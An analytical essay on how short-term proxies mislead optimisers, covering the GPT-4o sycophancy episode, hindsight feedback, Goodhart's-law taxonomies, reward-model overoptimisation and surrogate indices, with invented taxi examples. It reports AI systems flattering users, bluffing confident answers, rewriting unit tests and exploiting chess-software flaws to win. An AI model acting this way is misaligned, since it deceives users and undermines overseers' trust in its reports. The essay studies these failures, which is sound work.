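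Part of the cause was that OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward signal. In the explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the changes weakened the main reward signal, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* notes that the existing reward signals had kept sycophancy in check.

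An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are

$$\text{honest: } 8 - 3w, \qquad \text{flattering: } 6 + 3w.$$

Training favours the honest answer when $w$ is less than one third. Above that, it favours flattery, although neither signal has changed. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the proxy is misweighted.

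*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's pre-release evaluations on prepared examples missed the model's sycophancy. Human testers had instructions to look at tone and style, but not explicitly to watch for sycophancy. Some of them felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users in A/B tests had responded well. Those tests were a poor check on sycophancy, since a model trained to win approval tends to do well on tests that measure approval.

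In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback, and to give users more control over the assistant's behaviour. In the follow-up post, quoted by Constellation Research, OpenAI added that personal advice would become a more meaningful part of its safety work because it was seeing more such use than a year earlier.

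OpenAI explained this as short-sightedness, but the timing suggests that it was also measuring the wrong thing. Users complained within days, and some testers had noticed a problem before the launch, so seeing it didn't require months of data. Asking users later whether they were satisfied would help with advice they come to regret, but it would help less when someone remains pleased with an assistant that keeps confirming a false belief.

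The model's answers were plainly sycophantic. Any lasting harm to users is an inference, because OpenAI started removing the update after three days and its accounts of the incident include no later information about those users.

### Asking for feedback after the consequences

Developers could avoid some of these errors by collecting feedback later, but waiting weeks for every rating would make training very slow. *RLHS* (2025), by Liang and colleagues, tests a quicker alternative in which evaluators see a simulation of what happens next before they give a rating.

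The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Someone who judges an answer right away has to guess how useful it will turn out to be, and the answer itself influences that guess. A confident false promise can therefore get a higher rating than an honest admission of doubt.

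Suppose a customer asks whether a laptop will run a certain program, and the assistant doesn't know. There is an even chance that it will. Buying the laptop is worth 10 points to the customer if the program runs and −10 if it doesn't. The assistant can say yes, or it can tell the customer to check first, in which case the customer buys the laptop only if the program runs.

| Answer | Value the customer expects | Average value after the outcome |
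|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it will run" | 10 | 0 |
| "I'm not sure, check first" | 5 | 5 |

In this invented example, the bluff earns a better rating than the honest answer if the customer gives feedback immediately, before the bluff has failed. Collecting the rating after the outcome is known reverses that ranking.

Liang and colleagues compared training on simulated hindsight with standard training on immediate feedback in three tasks where the model acts as a consultant. They used simulated evaluators and also ran experiments with people. Hindsight training significantly improved how well the outcome served users (their utility), and their satisfaction stayed high. The researchers also found some evidence that a model trained on one task behaved better on others.

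The experiment addresses the delay more directly than the GPT-4o case, because it varies what evaluators know when they give feedback. But the later harm is simulated, so evaluators judge a plausible consequence written by a program rather than what happens to a real customer. This should work best when the consequences are simple, such as whether a product has a feature. The team acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages, in which causes and effects are spread over a long time. Advice about a career or a marriage would involve such processes.

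### Should assistants aim for long-run well-being?

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) focus on personal advice in *Position*. They argue that companies should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next answer. They accept that immediate preference is a reasonable target for coding or summarising, where people can usually judge the result at once. But when someone asks about a relationship or a difficult decision, the answer they want to hear may not be the one that serves them best.

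In one example, a person keeps asking an assistant for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant replies that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply may be reasonable on its own and would get a good rating. Repeated for weeks, the replies can delay an honest look at the situation, and no rating of a single answer would penalise that delay. The harm comes from many small steps, whereas a bad taxi trip has one identifiable destination.

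That also makes the harm hard to learn from. If someone reports after two months that they regret a decision, the developer has to work out which of several hundred answers contributed to it. Developers rely on ratings of single answers because they are plentiful and easy to train on. Anderson and colleagues add that commercial incentives reinforce this, because companies that charge by usage or aim for retention benefit when people keep talking. Retention was a ride-hailing platform's long-run goal that fares didn't capture, but it can be a poor measure of an adviser, since good advice may leave someone with less need to come back.

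They answer several objections to their proposal:

- Most people want an agreeable assistant, and one that challenges them could drive them away. Anderson and colleagues would leave the default as it is and let users choose the other mode.
- Tracking people's well-being could be unreliable and intrusive. They suggest voluntary follow-up questions days or weeks later, and point out that companies already optimise for engagement, which affects people's lives without anyone checking how.
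- A company that decides what is good for its users may impose its own values. In their proposal the assistant explains its disagreement in terms of the user's own goals, and the user can overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.
- Companies could change the product and leave the training alone. They reply that a model trained for approval would keep working against such features.

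The reply on privacy is only partly convincing. People who volunteer for follow-up questions may differ from those who don't, and someone who has become dependent on an assistant might be the least likely to report a problem. It is therefore safer to use these questions for evaluation, as the proposal does first, than as a reward, because a model rewarded for the answers could learn to influence them.

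The evidence that current assistants harm people in the long run is mixed. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic models reduced people's intentions to act considerately towards others and increased their dependence on the model. This study is the strongest support for their argument because it links the assistant's behaviour to something beyond the user's satisfaction, although people do not always act on their intentions.

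In a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed personal advice from AI, but their well-being did not improve. This counts against the assumption that advice people like and follow must be helping them, though it does not show that the advice made them worse off. Reports of users who lost sleep and lost touch with reality during long conversations describe serious harm. But journalists choose such cases because they are extreme, and we can't learn from them how common the harm is or whether those users would have become ill anyway.

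Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and complained again when it became cold. A mode that simply disagreed more would therefore not solve the problem. Their paper sets out what a less affirming mode should do but does not test one, so it is still unknown whether people would choose it, keep using it and end up better off.

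## How does this failure relate to Goodhart's law?

Ranking trips by fare fits the popular version of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops tracking its goal once it becomes a target, but it fits the original less well. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. Ranking by fare can fail without such a breakdown. In the two-zone example, the trip to the suburb costs the driver just as much in later earnings whether the driver takes it once by chance or a dispatcher assigns it all day.

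Most formal work on Goodhart's law is about what happens as an optimiser pushes harder on a proxy. When the proxy has a short horizon, its gap from the long-run objective depends on how long we wait before measuring, so only some of the formal results apply directly.

### Harder optimisation and the passage of time

The two drivers from the earlier example show the effect of time alone, with each fare counted at drop-off. After 45 minutes, the driver who always takes the suburban trip has made $30 and the one who stays in the centre has made $12. After four hours, the suburban driver has made $90 and the central driver $108. The central driver is now ahead, although neither has changed what they do and nobody has optimised any harder.

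Harder optimisation means picking the higher fare more consistently, or from a longer list of requests. A dispatcher that chose between the two trips at random would earn the driver $23.59 an hour, while one that always chose the higher fare would earn the driver $22.50. The fare measures immediate income exactly, but selecting high fares also selects long trips and poor destinations.

Let $F$ be a trip's fare and $C$ its continuation value, including the cost of the time it takes. Suppose that across all requests $C$ falls by $k$ dollars, on average, for each extra dollar of fare. The expected full value of a trip with fare $f$ is then

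$$\mathbb{E}[F + C \mid F = f] = \text{constant} + (1-k)f.$$

If $k$ is below 1, a higher fare is still the better choice on average, though it is worth less than it appears. If $k$ is above 1, each extra dollar of fare loses money. In the two-zone example, the suburban trip pays $18 more and has a continuation value $30.60 lower, so $k$ is 1.7 and each extra dollar costs the driver 70 cents. A longer list of requests increases the loss because the highest fare on the list is likely to be higher, but a dispatcher that ranked trips by full value would benefit from the longer list.

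### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can fail. The driver examples here are invented.

- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. If a dispatcher ranks trips by predicted fare, the top of the list will contain many trips whose fares it has overestimated.
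- *Extremal*: selection pushes the system into a region where the usual relationship no longer holds. Better-paid trips might go with better days inside the city, while the very highest fares come from trips into the countryside, where nobody needs a ride back.
- *Causal*: the optimiser intervenes and the relationship changes as a result. Fares and drivers' earnings both rise on busy evenings. If the platform doubles its fares on a quiet morning, it gets evening prices without the evening's passengers.
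- *Adversarial*: someone with a different goal takes advantage of the measure. If the platform gives the best requests to drivers with high average fares, some drivers will take longer routes.

A truncated horizon resembles regressional error, since the fare differs from the full value by whatever it leaves out, but regressional error alone can't explain the two-zone example. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, points out that when regressional error is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy is still the best choice in expectation. That holds if $k$ is below 1, but not in this example.

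The post also gives a test for the causal variant, which should disappear if the optimiser only selects cases where the proxy is already high and does nothing to raise it. A dispatcher choosing among trips that passengers have already requested doesn't raise any fare, yet it still loses money. A causal effect can add to this loss. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a region with so many windmills that they alter the wind, and sending ten cars to the same busy district alters the district in much the same way. The adversarial variant doesn't apply because it needs an opponent, and passengers going home to the suburb aren't working against the dispatcher.

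*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the remaining variant, extremal Goodhart, to extrapolating beyond the observed data. This variant would fit a city where only the rarest fares lead somewhere bad, but it is a poor fit for a choice between two everyday trips at $12 and $30.

The closest match is a special case that Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, where the goal depends on the metric and on something else:

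$$\text{Goal} \sim \text{normal}(X + \text{Metric},\ \sigma^2).$$

Here $X$ would be the continuation value. They count this case as regressional if $X$ behaves like the error the regulator already expected, and as extremal if it has a different distribution or a nonlinear effect. Fares are misleading because $X$ falls as the metric rises, and their simple model doesn't include such an $X$. Their conclusion lists "myopic consideration of goals" among the errors found in machine learning but doesn't assign it to a variant. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also disputes the boundaries between variants, objecting that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional one doesn't feel like what the original law was about.

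### Why almost any proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards put in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under each reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the true one.

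Unhackable proxies are rare because policies can be mixed. Suppose the proxy and the goal agree on the best and worst policies, and we rescale both measures so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 100. Another policy, B, scores 40 on the proxy and 60 on the goal. A policy that flips a coin once at the start, then follows either the best or the worst policy throughout, scores 50 on average on both measures. It therefore scores higher than B on the proxy but lower than B on the goal. We can find such a mixture whenever a policy scores differently on the two measures, so the proxy is unhackable only if every policy scores the same on both. In that case, the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the goal does.

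Skalse and colleagues prove this for ordinary policies too, which may choose at random in each state but can't store the result of an earlier random choice. The only other exception is a reward that rates every policy the same. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy are considered.

Safe simplifications exist when the optimiser has a finite list of policies. In one of the paper's examples, a robot decides which of three equally important rooms to clean. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

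The theorem gives both rewards the same discount factor, so it doesn't directly compare a short horizon with a long one. We can get around this by expressing the short horizon as a different reward, which scores each trip by its fare minus the best fare available at that moment. In the two-zone example, the suburban trip scores 0, the central trip −$18, and the return trip 0 because it is the only one available. No trip can score above 0, so an optimiser that maximises the total score over any horizon will always take the best-paid trip. The greedy dispatcher therefore behaves like a far-sighted one with the wrong reward. That reward is hackable because always going to the suburb scores higher, while going to the centre earns the driver more in the long run.

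A proxy is hackable if a misranked pair exists, even if training never finds it, and Skalse and colleagues concede that this definition is arguably too strict. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), as described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), give a more practical one. They start from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and count the proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Ranking by fare is also hackable by this definition if the reference policy is the dispatcher that chose at random, because that dispatcher earned the driver more.

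### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Optimising a bad proxy often improves the true objective at first, which makes the problem easy to miss. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later actions less weight. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. A reward function is then a direction in the space of frequencies, and the possible policies form a solid with flat faces.

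An optimiser moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, this also raises the true return. Eventually the optimiser reaches a face of the solid and can only continue along it. Moving along the face may then lower the true return even as it raises the proxy.

For example, suppose a driver can take short local trips, long city trips or out-of-town trips. Compared with a short trip, a long city trip pays $10 more and is worth $10 more once we count what follows. An out-of-town trip pays $15 more but is worth only $2 more. (These figures are invented.)

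| | Short / city / out-of-town | Average extra fare | Average extra value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% / 20% / 20% | $5.00 | $2.40 |
| No short trips left | 0% / 32% / 68% | $13.40 | $4.56 |
| Fares at their maximum | 0% / 0% / 100% | $15.00 | $2.00 |

At first, city and out-of-town trips both replace short ones, and the driver is better off. Once the short trips are gone, out-of-town trips can only replace city trips, and the driver ends up worse off than at the start, even though average fares have risen throughout.

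Karwowski and colleagues tested Goodhart's law in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated problems, with randomly drawn rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. That is frequent enough to worry about, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in real systems, because their designers don't choose rewards at random.

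They also derive a rule for when to stop training. The designer supplies θ, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the gain in proxy return per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's reward vector (after removing the part that can't affect the choice of policy). In the driver example, the angle is about 68°, and training stops at the middle row of the table. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but stopping early forwent an average of between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The rule also relies on the designer estimating θ accurately.

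In their experiments, training myopic agents made the drops slightly smaller, with a correlation of 0.07 between the discount factor and the size of the drop. But they used the same discount factor for the true return as for the proxy, so the myopic agents were also judged on short-term goals. The result therefore doesn't support giving a short horizon to an optimiser whose owner cares about the long run.

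The geometry applies to a short horizon once we rewrite the horizon as a reward, as above. Training with the short horizon and training with the rewritten reward end at the same policy but may take different paths to it, so the greedy dispatcher's true return need not rise before it falls.

### When the error has a heavy tail

How much harm strong optimisation does can depend on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as the goal plus an error:

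$$M = G + \xi.$$

Optimisation is represented by keeping only the cases where the proxy $M$ exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. The outcome depends on the tails of the goal $G$ and the error $\xi$, which describe how quickly very large values become rare. They become rare very fast in a normal distribution but stay fairly common in a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law. When the error is heavy-tailed, an enormous proxy score is therefore more likely to come from an enormous error than from an excellent result. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

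El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and study two cases. When both quantities are normal and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation among top scores shrinks to zero but the goal keeps improving. They call this benign. In their heavy-tailed case, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and the expected goal falls towards its minimum:

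$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a larger $b$ means a thinner tail. With $b = 3$, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. Oddly, a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster in this example. If the same kinds of tail come with an independent error, further optimisation merely stops helping. The tail therefore doesn't settle the matter alone, because the link between the error and the goal can turn useless optimisation into harmful optimisation.

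The model has no time in it, but we can apply it to fares by letting $M$ be the fare and $G$ the trip's full value. The error $\xi$ is then the continuation value with its sign reversed. For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are now the variances of the goal and the error, and $c$ is their covariance. For fares, the fraction equals the $1-k$ derived earlier. Their assumption that the goal varies more than the error keeps it positive. Without that assumption it can be negative, as in the two-zone example, where it would be −0.7. A short horizon can therefore do harm with no heavy tail anywhere, simply because continuation values fall faster than fares rise.

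These results also describe what happens as the threshold grows without limit. No real trip has an unlimited fare, and the earlier bound limits the loss on any one greedy choice.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't know in advance which case they are in, because nobody can write down the true goal. They conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimise such systems. The argument is weaker for dispatching, because a platform can record what drivers earn after each drop-off and estimate $k$ from its own data.

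### Over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements of a proxy failing under optimisation come from language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers had a large "gold" reward model label 100,000 pairs of answers instead, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels.

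They optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score followed these curves:

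$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can differ between the methods. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The team fitted this curve with $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions with $n$ up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores, and a larger language model didn't make over-optimisation worse. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, worked much like stopping early and didn't improve the best gold score for a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. They also note that independent, normally distributed noise would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it, so regressional error of this simple kind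 can't explain the fall.

Later work has made the KL penalty look less reliable. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a proof that, with heavy-tailed rewards, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small penalty and a low true reward. Researchers have also found similar failures without a learned reward model. Developers now often train models on checks such as unit tests for code, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes models that rewrite the tests or reach a correct answer through invented reasoning. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models told to beat a chess engine often exploited flaws in the software once they judged they couldn't win legally.

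Gao and colleagues' experiment involves no delay, since the proxy and the gold model both score an answer as soon as it is finished. It shows what happens as optimisation pressure increases, but does not test whether an answer that scores well today will still seem good in a month.

### Paying for one task out of two

Economists have a related model in which the optimiser is a person. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder, tying pay more closely to the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. Their standard example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore neglects pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

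Suppose a driver puts effort $x$ into completing trips and $y$ into looking after passengers. The platform pays $w$ per unit of $x$. It pays nothing for $y$, but the driver takes some pride in it, worth 1 per unit. If the cost of effort is $\tfrac12(x^2 + y^2 + xy)$, the driver does best with

$$x = \frac{4w-2}{3}, \qquad y = \frac{4-2w}{3}.$$

At $w = 1$ both efforts are 0.67. At $w = 1.5$ the driver puts 1.33 into trips and 0.33 into passengers, and at $w = 2$ the care for passengers disappears. (The cost function is invented, but the mechanism is Holmström and Milgrom's.)

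Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer should sometimes weaken the incentive pay for the task it can measure. If the unmeasured task is essential and the worker cares only about total effort, a fixed wage is best, because the worker is willing to do a certain amount anyway and has no reason to favour one task. This solution doesn't carry over to software, which has no intrinsic motivation. If a dispatcher receives the same reward for every match, the reward gives it no basis for choosing good matches over bad ones.

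The model covers a single period, so it includes delay only if the unmeasured task brings its benefit later. One of Holmström and Milgrom's applications comes close to this. A worker can use a machine hard today or keep it in good condition, and its future value is difficult to measure. If the worker owns the machine, they bear the loss from neglecting it, so the employer can tie pay closely to output with less risk of neglect. A driver who owns the car has the same reason to look after it. Where the car ends up doesn't affect the dispatcher's objective unless its reward or horizon includes what happens after the drop-off.

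## How can a long-run outcome be judged from early measurements?

A company can predict a long-run outcome from early measurements if it knows how the two were related in the past and if that relationship still holds for the change it is testing. The second condition is harder to meet, because a measurement that predicts retention well among existing users can rise while retention falls once the company changes its product to raise that measurement.

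Companies need such predictions because they make decisions much faster than users leave. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months. Three-month studies like Google's on ads blindness would be far too slow for most of these decisions.

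Retention is also noisy. Suppose 60% of users would normally still be active after six months, and a change raises this to 60.06%. A company would need about 10.5 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Even when users come back, it is hard to say why. They may have seen thousands of recommendations since their last visit, received a notification, or wanted something new. Ride-hailing companies have another problem with switchback tests, because every driver works under both dispatchers and the test can't show which one made a driver stay.

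### The surrogate index

Medical researchers often judge a cancer treatment by tumour size because survival takes too long to observe. Tumour size is then a surrogate, an early measurement used to predict a later outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into a single prediction of the outcome.

The method uses two datasets. The first comes from the past and contains people's surrogates $S$, background characteristics $X$ and late outcome $Y$. The second comes from a new experiment and contains $S$, $X$ and the treatment $W$, which is 1 for people who received the change and 0 for the rest. It lacks $Y$ because the late outcome hasn't happened yet.

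The surrogate index is the average outcome in the past data for people with given surrogates and characteristics:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s,\ X=x].$$

The analyst calculates this index for everyone in the new experiment and compares the two groups. If the experiment assigned people at random, the predicted long-run effect is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=0].$$

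When the index is a weighted sum of the surrogates, the effect on the index is the sum of the effects on the surrogates, each multiplied by that surrogate's weight.

Suppose a ride-hailing platform tries a new pay rule on a random half of its new drivers for four weeks. Its past data show that each additional day worked in the first four weeks goes with a 1.5-point higher chance of still driving after six months, and each additional dollar of hourly earnings with a 0.8-point higher chance. The new rule raises days worked by 0.4 and hourly earnings by $0.50. The predicted effect on retention is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1 point. (These figures are invented.)

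The prediction is correct under the following assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: the two groups in the experiment are comparable, given their characteristics. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy*: once we know people's surrogates and characteristics, knowing whether they received the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. In symbols, $W \perp Y \mid S, X$.
- *Comparability*: people with the same surrogates and characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in the past data and in the experiment.

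Surrogacy is the assumption most likely to fail. If the new pay rule also made earnings more erratic, and that drove people away, the index would not reflect this because it includes only days worked and average pay. The error can't be detected from the two datasets either, since neither contains both the treatment and the outcome. Athey and colleagues show that if surrogacy fails and the outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with any long-run effect. For a yes-or-no outcome such as retention, they can still calculate limits on the effect.

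### A test on nine years of job-training data

Athey and colleagues tested their method on Greater Avenues to Independence, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In a randomised trial in Riverside, the programme raised participants' employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set these long-run results aside and built an index using data from 13,725 people at three other sites. They then used the index to predict the nine-year effect in Riverside from the first few quarters of data there.

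| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Prediction from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Assuming that the average effect over the first six quarters would last would have overstated the long-run effect by more than 80%, because the early benefit later faded. The index, using six quarters of data, was close to the true figure. With only one quarter of data, however, the index was much further off than the simple average.

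We know that six quarters were enough only because the nine-year results exist. Athey and colleagues used those results to check surrogacy and found clear violations with three quarters or fewer. They suggest building a library that records which surrogates have worked for which kinds of programme, to guide later researchers.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) provides some evidence from business. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual 18-month revenue. Targeting customers based on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

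Unlike job training, most changes to a platform stay in place. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out that earlier surrogate methods were designed for the lasting effects of short treatments. A new dispatcher or a higher number of ads keeps affecting people after the experiment, in ways the early measurements could not have recorded. Surrogacy then fails almost by definition, and the prediction is only as good as the assumption that later exposure will work like early exposure.

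### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can even indicate the wrong direction for the long-run effect, a problem statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose half of a website's users are heavy users, who click on many ads and tend to stay, and the other half are light users. The company tests a version with more ads.

| | Ad clicks per month | Still active after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users, usual ads | 10 | 90% |
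| Light users, usual ads | 2 | 50% |
| **Average, usual ads** | **6** | **70%** |
| Heavy users, more ads | 12 | 88% |
| Light users, more ads | 2.4 | 47% |
| **Average, more ads** | **7.2** | **67.5%** |

In the past data, heavy users make 8 more clicks than light users and are 40 points more likely to stay, which is 5 points per click. The new version raises clicks by 1.2, so an index based on clicks predicts that retention will rise by 6 points. It actually falls by 2.5. (These figures are invented too.)

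The index is wrong by 8.5 points, for two reasons. First, clicks predict retention only because both depend on how much people like the website. If the company compared only people who use the website about equally often, it might find no connection between clicks and retention. The index would then predict no change, which would remove 6 points of the error. The other 2.5 points come from annoyance at the ads, which makes people leave without reducing their clicks. To predict that loss, the company would have to measure something that annoyance does affect, such as how often people visit.

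*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes the same two requirements: no unobserved factor may influence both the early measurements and the outcome, and the whole effect must pass through the early measurements. Adding more surrogates helps with the second requirement but may not help with the first. In practice, a company can't simply sort its users into heavy and light users, because the common cause may be something it doesn't observe, such as how much free time they have. That paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develop versions of the index meant to handle such hidden causes, but these versions rely on other assumptions.

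Athey and colleagues give an example in which the type of treatment changes. Clicks on informative ads may predict purchases, because people click when they want the product. If the company then tests a clickbait ad, clicks rise but interest in the product does not, so predictions based on clicks alone would be too high. Also measuring time spent on the seller's site would reduce this error, since someone tricked into clicking will probably leave quickly.

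The problem also occurs in real data. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment on the number of ads at Pandora, an internet radio service. Researchers compared its results with estimates from several observational methods, some with detailed controls for differences between users. These estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

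A company with many past experiments can avoid part of this problem by checking whether the changes that raised a proxy also raised the long-run outcome. This correlation across experiments can have the opposite sign to the correlation across users. On the invented website, people who click more are more likely to stay, but experiments that varied the number of ads would show retention falling as clicks rise. The correlation across experiments is the better guide because the company wants to know what its changes do.

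Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, developed a way to choose short-term metrics that stand in for a long-term outcome, and applied it to 307 experiments on a large recommendation system. They first had to account for noise that makes proxies look better than they are. Random assignment may put a few more heavy users in one group, which then has both more clicks and higher retention even if the two versions of the website are identical. Over many experiments, these chance differences produce a correlation between clicks and retention that is unrelated to the changes being tested.

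The distortion can be large. In one of the team's simulated examples, the true effects on the proxy and the outcome have a correlation of 0.2, while the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance, so the measured effects would have a correlation of (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/3 ≈ 0.53. Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate the noise within each experiment and use a statistical model to separate it from the true effects. Sigerson and colleagues describe another solution, which is to split each experiment's users into two random halves and compare the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the outcome in the other. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it no longer creates a false correlation.

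A good proxy also has to move enough to be measurable in a short test. Let $\Delta^N$ be a change's true effect on the long-run outcome, $\Delta^P$ its true effect on the proxy, and $\hat\Delta^P$ the effect on the proxy that the experiment measures. Tripuraneni and colleagues define the quality of a proxy as

$$\text{corr}(\Delta^N, \hat\Delta^P) = \frac{\text{corr}(\Delta^N, \Delta^P)}{\sqrt{1 + \Xi/\text{Var}(\Delta^P)}},$$

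where $\Xi$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The top of the fraction is how closely the proxy follows the outcome, and the bottom is larger when noise hides the proxy's movements.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose visits in the second week have a true correlation of 0.8 with the long-run outcome, and time spent has a true correlation of 0.5. In a test with a million users, the noise variance is 8 times the variance of the true effects for visits, but only 0.25 times for time spent. Time spent is then the better proxy, with a quality of 0.45 against 0.27. With 100 million users, the noise variance of both metrics is a hundredth as large, and visits are the better proxy, at 0.77 against 0.50.

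The team compared its method with an earlier one by Richardson and colleagues, which counts how often a proxy leads to the right decision. A proxy gains a point when it and the long-run outcome move significantly in the same direction, and loses one when they move significantly in opposite directions. After rescaling, a perfect score is 1. One of the three candidate metrics scored 0.61 but moved significantly in only 6% of the experiments. Another moved in 37% but scored 0.22. The best weighted combination scored 0.67 and moved in 18%, while a combination chosen by the earlier method scored 0.61 and moved about equally often. All these figures come from experiments that were not used to choose the weights.

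Even the best combination had a quality of only 0.30. If that figure is taken at face value and effects are normally distributed around zero, the combination's measured effect has the same sign as the true long-run effect in about 60% of experiments. Many of the errors would be in experiments with tiny effects, where a wrong decision does little harm. Still, the low agreement is a reason not to treat a single good result on a proxy as proof of a long-run gain.

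The method also assumes that the next experiment will resemble the previous ones. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave an example of how this can fail. In past experiments, engagement after 7 days might have predicted engagement after 60 days. A team that needs a good 7-day result could then send everyone a notification every 7 days, which raises 7-day engagement without giving people any reason to stay. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because the team's intervention breaks the relationship that made 7-day engagement a useful proxy.

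### What platforms have found

Sigerson and colleagues' review is based on a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, and that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting papers. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

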